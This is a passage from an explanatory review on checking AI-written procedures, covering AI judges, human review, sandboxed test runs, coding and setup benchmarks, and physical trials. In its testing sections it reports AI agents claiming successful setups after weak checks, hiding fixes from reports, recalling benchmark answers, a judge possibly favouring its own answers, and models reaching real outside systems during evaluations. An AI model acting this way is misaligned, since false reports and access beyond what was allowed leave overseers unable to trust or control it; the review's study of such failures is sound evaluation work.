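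Next, the system turns the repaired text into a graph that shows which steps depend on which, then translates the steps into a standard vocabulary of 26 actions. An instruction to add dye to every occupied well, for example, becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are occupied. Finally, the system groups related actions and assigns each group to a device that can do all of it, or to a person if no device can. It checks the code for each device against that device's limits and runs it in a simulator if one is available.

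Li and colleagues tested the first stage on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted fault. LabCompiler ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and had notes from 400 practice cases. It had to name the kind of fault in each protocol and repair the fault. Two AI judges scored the repairs, and a score of 100 meant every fault was fully resolved.

| Planted fault | Right kind named, model alone | Right kind named, LabCompiler | Repair score, model alone | Repair score, LabCompiler |
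|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 69.8% | 93.8% | 37.3 | 44.4 |
| Vague action or quantity | 37.0% | 64.2% | 23.7 | 35.3 |
| Wrong quantity or material | 49.0% | 85.6% | 35.0 | 63.9 |
| Contradiction between steps | 47.4% | 66.8% | 47.7 | 72.4 |

LabCompiler did better than the model alone on every measure, but it was much better at recognising that a step was missing than at supplying it. Its diagnoses would therefore help a user more than its repairs. In a separate comparison without the practice notes, the repeated attempts raised repair scores by 10.4 points for contradictions but only 1.7 points for missing steps, probably because the rest of the text often shows how to resolve a contradiction but may give no clue to a missing step.

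LabCompiler also did fairly well on 259 protocols with natural errors from teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. It named the right kind of fault in 76.8% of them, and its repairs scored 55.5. But every protocol in both tests contained a fault, so the results don't show how often LabCompiler would try to repair a sound one. This false rejection rate matters a good deal when most protocols are sound.

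LabCompiler leaves people to resolve scientific ambiguities that the available evidence can't settle and to do work that no device can do. In 100 protocols, experts assigned 267 of 643 groups of actions to people. LabCompiler's choice of device or person matched the experts' about 75% of the time, and on average it produced code that passed the device checks for 63% of the groups meant for machines. Li and colleagues warn that the system's "verified" label means only that a protocol passed the screening. They ran no laboratory experiments to test whether the repaired protocols worked.

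### AI judges and rubrics

A fixed rule can't decide whether a change to an experiment makes scientific sense, so researchers often ask an AI judge. Judging is easier if someone has already listed what a good answer must contain. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides such lists for 149 tasks based on changes that scientists made to published protocols in their own work. A model receives a protocol and a scientist's question about changing it. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, then scores the model's answer on one criterion at a time. Many of the criteria concern how the change affects later steps.

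Each criterion has a weight and gets a score of 0, 1 or 2. The overall score is the sum of each weight times its score, divided by twice the sum of the weights. For example, an answer that scores 2, 1 and 0 on criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 gets (10 + 3 + 0) / 20, or 65%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2% on the 149 tasks, and the other eight models averaged between 34.1% and 47.1%. The researchers chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on routine changes.

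The choice of judge also affected the scores. When Claude Opus 5 regraded the answers to 20 of the tasks, it gave exactly the same score as GPT-5.6 Terra on 81.2% of the criteria and almost never differed by more than one point. But it was more lenient, raising the average overall score from 41.4% to 47.1%. The scores for its own answers rose most, from an average of 55.0% to 65.6%, which would have turned a fail into a pass if the pass mark were 60%. Claude Opus 5 may have favored its own work, but better answers generally gained more, so a lenient judge without that preference might have produced the same pattern.

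Sivakumar and colleagues report agreement between two AI judges, but not between the judges and experts. Li and colleagues compared their judges with experts by having eight biologists rescore 30% of the models' responses. Two biologists scored each of these responses without knowing which model had written it or how the judges had scored it. Across the tasks, the experts' and the judges' average scores differed by less than two points.

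The averages are close, but they can match even when the judge and the experts disagree about individual repairs. A judge that wrongly passed ten repairs and wrongly failed ten others would match the experts' average exactly. The comparison therefore supports using AI judges to rank systems, but it is weak evidence that a judge's verdict on a particular protocol is right.

Someone with a new procedure rarely has a ready-made rubric, but the list of critical steps and limits that an expert wrote before reading the procedure can serve as one. For the shop, a judge could check whether the twelve steps stop new orders before the copy begins or transfer the late ones afterwards, which is much easier than deciding whether the procedure is good.

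### Why several judges can miss the same fault

Adding judges can catch more faults, but only if the judges don't all miss the same ones. When five judges each miss 15% of faults, a majority vote misses less than 3% if their misses are unrelated, but still misses 15% if they all miss the same faults.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how well six openly available models judge the work of AI agents that looked up results and placed orders in a simulated hospital record system. Each model judged 193 correct runs and 416 copies of them, each with one planted fault, such as an order for the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. The main measure, discrimination, is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

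The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six combined scored only about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Individual judges flagged 49% of misreported values on average, but a majority vote flagged only 35%, because it discards warnings that only a minority of judges raise. In nine of 40 sampled wrong approvals, the judge's explanation included the contradiction between the reported value and the record, but the judge still called the run safe.

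A checker with fixed rules added much more, because it missed different faults:

| Planted fault | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All eight kinds | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the faults. This result probably makes the checker look better than it is, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs, so it couldn't raise false alarms on them as it sometimes would in ordinary use. But the finding that a second method helps more than a sixth judge doesn't depend on the exact figure.

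Specialist training didn't make a judge more reliable either. MedGemma, a model trained on medical material, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges, including the general model of the same size and family, caught all nine.

False alarms become a problem when faults are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be about real faults, compared with 63% if 5% of runs were faulty. A reviewer who keeps getting false alarms may stop checking the warnings. Requiring the judge to name the faulty step helps, because the reviewer can then dismiss a false alarm quickly.

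### People who use AI help

A person and a model are less likely to make the same mistakes than two models are. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The correlation between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and either model's. A human reviewer therefore adds more to one model's verdict than a second model does, at least if the human judges independently.

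The researchers tested two ways of helping people answer questions. Most were about facts, conversations or deception, but 640 were about whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. In the first method, Claude Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, and the person chose the final answer.

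In the second method, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered each one several times to see how consistent the answers were. It filled in the consistent answers, which the person could edit, and left the others blank. It then either split the remaining questions further or combined the answers into a final one for the person to review.

Three people judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted:

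| Items | Without AI | With possible answers | With smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% correct | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Those that Claude Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Those that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people with help did better on items that the model got right, by 7.3 points with the first method and 11.5 points with the second, but corrected far fewer of its errors. Of the unsafe plans, which come closest to procedures, people wrongly accepted about 10% without help, 19% with possible answers and 15% with smaller questions. With help, they also rejected fewer safe plans.

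Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception items, when the model's top answer was wrong and another listed answer was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. In one item, a trading program reported to its manager that it had considered an insider's tip. All three people without help correctly judged the report not deceptive, while all three who saw the model's suggestions called it deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the first group.

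The smaller questions often left people with little to do. On a set of questions about world cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the answers. In another case, Gemini's final answer about a Danish film director was correct, but the method didn't show people that answer. The facts Gemini had filled in led three people to name three different wrong directors. Breaking a problem into parts can therefore create errors that the model wouldn't have made alone.

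These comparisons are observational, so they can't show that the help caused the changes. The records don't establish that the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, and the groups may have differed in skill or care. Only 11 people judged the robot items without help, making about 175 judgements each, while the other two groups had 21 and 43 people. A few unusually careful people could have raised the 89.7% considerably. Each method also used a different model, so the study can't show which method is better. On two sets of items, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, which may have made their advice worse.

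Still, accuracy on the cases the models got wrong fell by about 15 points with both methods, which agrees with the experiments in which people followed wrong advice. Shi and colleagues also tried combining answers that people and models had given separately. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0% with Claude Sonnet, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. But the researchers' automatic methods for choosing between them gained almost nothing on average. They suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgement before showing any advice. Yan's experiment with trainee teachers supports the second suggestion.

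### Which checks to run first

Checks based on fixed rules should come first. They take little time once someone has written the rules, and an expert shouldn't have to spend an hour on a procedure that uses a missing package or a quantity without a unit. Checking that each package exists also has to come before any test, because installing an attacker's package can do harm even if the rest of the procedure never runs.

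The expert should then review the procedure and record a verdict before seeing an AI judge's opinion. The judge can then compare the procedure with the expert's list, and the expert can check each warning against the documentation. The expert shouldn't withdraw an objection just because the judge finds nothing. Whoever changes a step should run the fixed rules again.

All these checks work from descriptions, which can be wrong about the place where the procedure will run. When Ghafouri's judges could see the agents' actions but not the record system's responses, discrimination was 0.39 lower, and they flagged 39% of correct runs instead of 7%. The effect on written procedures may be smaller, because part of that loss came from misreported values, which nobody can spot without the true ones. But there are no responses to examine until someone runs the procedure, so none of these checks can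 show whether maintenance mode blocks every order in this shop.

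## Running commands and code in a test environment

To learn whether maintenance mode blocks every order in this shop, someone has to switch it on and try to place some. In an execution test, someone tries out a whole procedure in the same way and judges the result by the success criterion. The tester works in a test environment, an isolated copy of the real setting in which steps can run without lasting harm. For commands and code, the test goes in this order:

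1. Write down the success criterion.
2. Build the test environment and check that it is isolated.
3. Record the starting state.
4. Follow the text literally and add nothing.
5. Check the result of each step before starting the next.
6. Compare the end state with the criterion, and look for unwanted side effects.
7. Repeat the test from a clean start, then under altered conditions.
8. Test the way back.

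### Choosing the success criterion

A tester who picks the criterion after the run can easily pick one that the run happened to meet. A faulty result can also lower the standard without anyone noticing. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, guarded against this when measuring how well AI systems install Python projects. Many projects come with their own tests, and one way to check an installation is to see whether those tests load. If the installation is incomplete, only some of the tests may be found, and the result will look perfect if those are counted as the full set. The researchers had a strong coding agent try to install each of 200 projects three times beforehand, and used the largest number of tests it reliably found as a fixed target.

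The shop's owner could make the same mistake by checking that every order in the new database also exists in the old one. The faulty procedure would pass, because every order in the new database came from the old one. The check must instead confirm that every order in the old database is also in the new one, with the same customer, items and amount. The criterion should also specify when to compare the databases, which here is after step 10 and before the shop reopens in step 11.

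### Building a copy and checking its isolation

The copy should match the live shop in everything that could affect the result, including the software versions, the settings and the amount of data. A nearly empty database would copy in a second or two, so hardly any orders could arrive during step 5, and the fault would probably stay hidden even with simulated customers.

The copy's connections to the outside world should differ from the live shop's. A copied shop still contains the addresses and passwords of the live servers. Unless someone changes them, step 12 could erase the live database during the test, and the copy could email real customers about simulated orders. The tester should give the copy its own passwords, which the live servers reject, and block its access to outside networks.

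*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) describes a strict version of this. Each trial ran in a new container, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files and software. The container had no network access, and the researchers discarded it afterwards. Installations that needed further packages failed because they couldn't download them, so the researchers measured whether the AI assistant ran an installation command, not whether the command succeeded. Similarly, the real payment company can't confirm orders in the shop's copy, so the tester needs a small program that sends simulated confirmations.

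The test environment's isolation also needs testing. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Before step 1, the shop's tester should try to reach a public website, the live database and the mail server from inside the copy. All three attempts should fail, and the tester should repeat them after step 3, which changes the network settings.

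### Recording the start and following the text

The tester next records the software versions, free disk space, settings and number of orders, and saves a snapshot of the whole environment so that each later run can start from the same point.

Experts may find it harder than novices to follow the text literally. An administrator who has moved many shops might close this one before copying, out of habit, and report that the faulty procedure works. If a step is unclear or fails, the tester should record what was missing and that the procedure failed as written. The tester should then put any correction in the text and restart the test from the snapshot. Otherwise the fix may exist only on the test machine, and the next user will hit the same problem.

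An AI agent can also carry out the steps, but it may fix faults as it goes and leave the fixes out of its report. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* took its records from the container rather than from what the assistant wrote. Anyone who tests with an agent should do the same, then compare the commands it ran with the written steps.

Checking after each step makes a fault easier to locate, but an early check doesn't replace one at the end. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work by typing commands, describes an agent that had to install a package called pymagsac. The agent built the software repeatedly and checked along the way whether the package would load, but made no checks in the last part of its run, and the final evaluation couldn't find the package.

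### Testing the shop's twelve steps

Suppose the test environment starts with 12,000 orders and the copy in step 5 takes 40 minutes. The tester starts maintenance mode six minutes after the copy ends. These numbers and the results below are illustrative.

| Run | Orders in old database | Orders in new database | Missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original steps, no customers | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 | Pass |
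| 2. Original steps, one order every two minutes | 12,023 | 12,000 | 23 | Fail |
| 3. Steps 5 and 6 swapped, one order every two minutes | 12,005 | 12,005 | 0 | Pass |
| 4. Same as run 3, plus two late payments | 12,007 | 12,005 | 2 | Fail |
| 5. Same as run 4, but with a ten-minute wait before the copy | 12,007 | 12,007 | 0 | Pass |

Run 1 follows the faulty procedure exactly and passes because no orders arrive. In run 2, simulated orders start arriving when the copy begins. Twenty arrive during the copy and three more before the shop closes, and all 23 exist only in the old database. A check straight after step 5 would show 20 missing orders and point to the copy as the cause.

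In run 3, the tester starts the simulated orders ten minutes before closing the shop. The shop accepts five and refuses the rest, so the copy includes every accepted order. Run 4 adds two customers who start paying just before the shop closes. The payment company confirms their orders a minute after the copy has begun, and the old database records them even though the shop is in maintenance mode.

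The ten-minute wait in run 5 solves the problem only for payments that take less than ten minutes. It would be better to have the user check that no payments are pending before starting the copy. The tester should also vary the amount of data, the number of customers and the quality of the connection between the servers. The number of runs needed depends on how rare a failure the owner wants to rule out.

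A tester who compares only the number of orders can miss the fault. If the tester compares the databases after step 11 in run 2, and the new server has already taken 23 new orders, both databases contain 12,023 orders. The order numbers may match as well, because both counters continued from 12,000. The tester would have to compare the customers, items and amounts to see that the last 23 orders differ.

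Some side effects don't involve orders. In step 3, the user lets two machines connect to the new server, and a careless setting could let in any machine on the internet. The tester should compare the settings from before and after the run, and also confirm that a third machine can't connect when it tries.

Step 12 comes after seven days without errors. A tester can skip the wait, but should record this as a departure from the text. Without the wait, the test can't show whether a weekly job, such as a sales report, still depends on the old database.

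### Testing the way back

In step 7, the user reopens the shop on the old server if the log contains an error. To test this, the tester can cause an error, for example by filling the new server's disk during the copy. The log should contain the error, and the shop should reopen with all its orders.

The procedure doesn't explain how to undo the changes once step 7 is done. By step 10, the shop's settings contain the new server's address, and if the pages fail to load, a user in a hurry might reopen the shop without changing it back. The tester should therefore stop a run at step 10 and try to undo the changes using only the written instructions. The attempt fails as soon as the tester has to guess what to do.

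Snapshots make it easy to overlook this. In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that takes a snapshot before trying certain repairs to an installation. Because a repair can seem to work and then cause a conflict several steps later, the agent can return to any earlier snapshot, not just the latest. This is very useful in a test environment, but restoring a snapshot shows only that the snapshot works. On the live server, restoring one taken before step 11 would delete every order the new server had accepted since.

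### How often generated installation steps work

Researchers have tested installation instructions far more than database migrations. In both, each step depends on earlier ones, and the machine may lack something the writer assumed it had. But in most of the installation studies, an AI agent chose its own commands and could react to errors, so the success rates don't directly measure how well a fixed list of steps works.

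Two studies come closer to testing fixed instructions. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) asked AI coding agents for complete projects, including lists of every required package. The researchers then tried to run each project in a clean environment with only what the AI had supplied, and 68.3% worked.

In early experiments for *Deploy-Master* (2026), a model wrote instructions for building scientific software, mainly from each project's documentation. Only 50% to 60% of the builds succeeded, largely because the documentation was out of date or didn't match the software. The finished system runs the instructions, revises them after a failure and tries again. Its builds succeeded more than 95% of the time across tens of thousands of tools, though a successful build doesn't show that the software works correctly. The early experiments may have covered different tools, but the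 size of the gain suggests that many faults are easy to repair once someone has run the steps.

Agents' success rates depend heavily on which projects are tested and how success is measured. In Zhou and colleagues' test of 100 Python projects, their agent, SetupX, succeeded on 92%, compared with 73% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the same model. But in Pan and colleagues' test, SetupX built a working environment for only 52.5% of projects, compared with 71.5% for Claude Code and 81.0% for their own system. Pan and colleagues had favoured projects that another agent couldn't set up within ten steps, and they measured success differently. Each team's system also came first in its own test, which is another reason to treat both rankings as provisional.

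The causes of failure are more useful to someone who has to check a procedure. *HerAgent* (2026) classified failed set-ups as follows:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing packages or other components | 45.6% |
| Conflicts between packages | 17.5% |
| Errors in generated files, such as wrong paths | 12.5% |
| Wrong choice of check | 12.5% |
| Missing system tools | 6.3% |
| Incompatible language or tool versions | 4.6% |
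| Incomplete preparation of the tests | 1.0% |

*EnvPilot* (2026) found a different pattern. Its agent succeeded 77.68% of the time in its best trial, and 60% of the 25 remaining failures involved wrong versions or trouble activating the environment. The agent often chose the right tool but the wrong version. The two studies used different categories and systems, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both suggest that a tester should carefully check the starting conditions, especially which software and versions must already be installed.

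### Weak tests

An agent can test its own work and still be wrong about it. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave five models 51 tasks. Each task was to take a bare machine and set up the software behind a published research paper. A hidden program then ran a small version of an experiment from the paper. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 51.0% of the time and the weakest 7.8%. Newer models would probably do better.

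In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop before it ran out of time or steps. In 60 of these, it also wrote a summary in which it reported that the set-up had succeeded. The three strongest models had run a meaningful check in every case where they stopped too early, but the check was too weak or tested the wrong thing. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed software for adapting language models and successfully tested it on a toy model. The real experiment failed immediately because it needed a package that the toy model didn't use.

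A model's statement that it has tested a procedure is weak evidence unless the record shows what it tested. The same is true of people. Reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, for example, relied on a few simple inputs.

Far more set-ups can pass a superficial check than work in real use. *EnvBench* (2025), a collection of set-up tasks, counts a set-up as successful if the script finishes normally and an automatic check reports no errors. For Python projects, the check looks for missing packages without running the project. When Zhou and colleagues tested EnvBench's own set-up tool, 90% of projects passed this check, but only 38% passed when their system tried to load the packages. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), the software for the graphics cards was correctly matched in 79.5% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the agent, but the project's own program ran on one card in only 41.9% to 48.8%.

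A test can also pass because it misses the fault it is meant to detect. In *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), AI systems had to write scripts that reproduced a reported bug. On average, 12.7% of outcomes were scripts that passed while the bug was still in the code.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find such weaknesses. The project grades code written by AI models. When a model writes tests for a repair, the graders run those tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail. The people who design the grading also try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. The shop's tester can similarly check that the comparison works by deleting one order from the new database and confirming that the comparison then fails.

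### Overly strict tests

A test that is too strict rejects correct work. SWE-bench Verified, once a widely used test of AI coding, contains 500 real problems from open-source software. A model receives a problem description and the code, and its solution must pass hidden tests. Three experts checked each problem before it was included.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

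- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of solving the problem. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, although the description never mentioned that name and a correct solution didn't need it.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
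- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole collection. But even if all the other problems were perfect, the flawed ones, about 82, would make up 16% of the 500.

The shop's tester could make both mistakes. A test that requires the shop to be closed throughout the copy would reject a sound continuous migration, which transfers late orders while the shop stays open. A test that requires pages to load faster than before would reject a procedure that was never meant to speed them up. Lu and colleagues' designers look for this kind of mistake by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the test rejects that solution, it is too rigid. The owner could likewise try the comparison on a migration method known to work.

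OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one case, the hidden tests required a detail from the software's release notes, and the model's reasoning included it. A test can therefore reject a sound solution and still pass a model that remembers the answer. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't show the test to a model that is revising the procedure.

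### Work that passes but isn't acceptable

Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In these experiments, models with high scores on earlier coding tests often wrote changes that were unacceptable to maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. FrontierCode tries to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a model's changes. Maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task and list the faults that would make them reject a change, such as wrong results, unnecessary edits to other files, or code that will be hard to maintain.

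In one task, a model had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The output was the same, so an ordinary test would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The solution failed the maintainers' criteria.

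Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. When the benchmark launched in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The score is an average over weighted criteria, and any solution with a fault serious enough for rejection gets zero, so it isn't the share of acceptable solutions.

Code changes that a project has accepted can still have faults. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, and Cognition's reviews often found rare cases that the original changes handled badly.

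Some of the new criteria cover unstated requirements that a competent programmer would infer. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, a thorough solution fixes both. The shop's criterion has a similar gap because it covers only orders. If the owner kept the shop open during the copy and added a step to transfer the late orders, every order would reach the new server and the procedure would pass. But a customer who had changed their delivery address during the copy would find the old address in their account, and their next parcel might go there.

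## Trials with people and physical materials

A failed trial of a physical procedure can spoil a batch of cells or injure a patient, and the tester can't undo that by restoring a snapshot, as they could after a failed test of the shop's migration. Physical procedures also depend on the skill of whoever carries them out and on materials that vary, and some of their effects take months to appear.

### What the text leaves out

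A correct and precise instruction can fail because the reader can't carry it out. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, asked 100 adults without recent training to press a manikin's chest 50 mm deep, the minimum that international guidelines recommend. On average they pressed 44.5 mm, and only 35% came within 5 mm of the target. Looking at a printed 50 mm line barely changed that share (36%). The study measured only five compressions per attempt, so it can't show how people would do over several minutes. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the instruction.

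The expert studies of chatbots' first-aid answers counted a missing compression depth as an omission, yet most of these 100 people couldn't have followed a stated depth accurately. In earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite, callers did better when a dispatcher told them to "push as hard as you can" than when they heard a number. A reviewer would probably mark that phrase as vague. The Department of Energy's advice to give quantities as numbers suits a worker with a gauge, which a bystander doesn't have.

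Some skills are hard to put into words. *Hand by Hand* (2025), which describes an assistant for learning physical skills, notes that most systems built on language models give spoken or visual feedback and don't guide the learner's hands.

Materials vary, so a faulty procedure can pass a single test by luck. Suppose a school caretaker asks a model how to mend wooden chairs with loose legs. The model writes five steps: pull out the leg, spread wood glue on its end, push it back in, clamp the joint for 24 hours and return the chair to the classroom. The steps leave out scraping off the old glue, which ordinary wood glue sticks to poorly. The repair may still hold on a chair whose old glue has crumbled away, so the tester needs to try the steps on several chairs of different ages.

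The fault may also take time to appear. A badly glued chair leg can feel firm the next morning and come loose after two months of pupils leaning back, so firmness after 24 hours is a poor success criterion. A better one is that the leg hasn't moved after a term of ordinary use, although rocking the chair under a weight a few thousand times may give an earlier answer.

### Testing in stages

Nuclear plants and makers of medical devices commonly test instructions in stages, starting with the ones that can do no harm. Applied to the chairs, four common stages would look like this:

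| Stage | What happens | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Desk check | A carpenter reads the steps and asks what each one requires and changes | No step removes the old glue |
| Walk-through | The caretaker goes through the steps with the chair, glue and clamps, but glues nothing | The clamps are too short |
| Simulation | The caretaker mends a discarded chair, and someone then loads the joint until it breaks | The joint breaks along the old glue |
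| Supervised run | The caretaker mends one classroom chair while the carpenter watches | A teacher needs the chair back before the 24 hours are up |

Operators at a nuclear plant can walk through a procedure in the control room, pointing to each control without touching it. In a simulator, instructors can then add a failure that would be unsafe to cause in a real plant. A medical device maker can watch nurses or patients use a device in a mock ward or living room, with only its instructions to help them.

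Each stage can miss different problems. A desk check depends on what the reader knows. A walk-through changes nothing, so it can't show whether a step has its intended effect. A simulation is only useful to the extent that it resembles the real situation, and people do chest compressions more calmly on a manikin than on a dying relative. A supervised run uses the real setting, but the supervisor may unintentionally help it succeed. The supervising carpenter should agree beforehand to step in only to prevent harm, and should record any help as something missing from the text.

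After a correction, testing has to resume at the earliest stage the correction could affect. For example, if the new text tells the caretaker to scrape the joint, the school needs another walk-through to check that the caretaker has a scraper.

### What a good trial needs

The people in a trial should know about as much as the intended users, whereas reviewers should have done the task before. A carpenter would scrape off the old glue from habit, even if the steps left this out, much as an experienced administrator might close the shop before copying. A caretaker who has never mended a chair is more likely to do only what the steps say.

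Participants get only the text, with no hints from whoever commissioned it. It helps to ask them first what they would do without the text. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, did this with 385 people who had to decide whether a patient should seek emergency care, see a doctor later or stay at home. Participants chose before and after reading an AI's advice. When measuring reliance, the researchers excluded anyone whose first choice already agreed with the advice, because the advice may not have influenced them.

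A trial also needs a comparison group that uses ordinary sources. If 70% of the caretakers' repairs hold, the school can't tell whether the text helped, because caretakers who watch a free video might manage 80%. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to use an AI may differ in skill from people who would rather not.

Whoever judges the outcome shouldn't know which group produced it. This is easy with the chairs, because a tester can load numbered joints without knowing who made them. It is harder when the judge has to watch people work, and in those cases a measuring instrument is often better than an observer.

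Finally, someone has to record what each participant did, to tell whether a failure came from the text or the user. A pilot study, *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, had callers follow a dispatcher's instructions on a manikin. Sound and video recordings, along with the manikin's measurements of the compressions, let the researchers compare what the dispatcher asked for with what the caller did. The dispatchers didn't know the emergency was simulated, so they had no reason to behave unusually well.

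With such a record, the results of the chair trial fall into four groups:

| | The repair holds | The repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| The caretaker followed every step | The text worked on this chair | Suspect the text, then the materials |
| The caretaker departed from a step | The departure may have saved the repair | Find out why the caretaker departed from it |

If one caretaker in ten removes the clamp after two hours, that is probably a slip. If six in ten do, they may have overlooked the waiting time in a long sentence, or their schools can't spare the chairs for a day. A procedure that works when followed exactly is still a bad choice for people who can't follow it.

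Measuring one outcome is rarely enough to test a procedure. *Enhancing the Chain of Survival*, a review of phone apps for CPR, includes a German trial in which an app improved teenagers' compressions on a manikin but delayed their start. A trial that measured only the depth of compressions would have missed the delay. In an American trial in the same review, people certified in CPR began after 34 seconds on average, while users of two different apps took 55 and 86 seconds. These were conventional apps, not chatbots, but any procedure people have to read in an emergency could cause the same delay.

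Trials can also compare two wordings of the same procedure. In a randomised simulation with untrained people, *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR* tested a dispatcher's script rewritten in simpler, action-based prompts. With the new script, people recognised the cardiac arrest and began compressions faster and more accurately, but the overall quality of CPR stayed about the same. Reviewers might also have preferred the simpler script, but only a trial could show which of these outcomes it improved.

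### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with most of these features. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks, ranging from measuring liquids to growing cells. Together the tasks modelled work that could have harmful uses, so the researchers wanted to know how much AI would help a beginner. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

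Participants received a goal for each task but no procedure, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those of both groups, so the assessors couldn't tell whose work they were measuring. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a mark to favour either group.

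| Result | AI and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main outcome, in the first row, was completing the core tasks, which four people did with AI and five did without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the completion rate. If AI had doubled people's odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

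On the cell-growing task, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance when the analysis included all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but this comparison leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and dropouts may have differed between the groups. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

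People with AI got further even when they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers' statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. This is a mixed result for someone who has to decide whether to accept a procedure, because getting through nine steps out of ten may teach a beginner a lot without achieving the procedure's stated result.

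Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true effect lies in this range, which runs from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

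In a survey, specialists and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, far more than did. They overestimated both groups, so they seem mainly to have underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, not only to have misjudged AI.

The participants' records suggest some reasons why AI didn't help more. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task they often recommended the wrong materials, which is hard for a beginner to notice. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but asked for the right ones about as often as people without it. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

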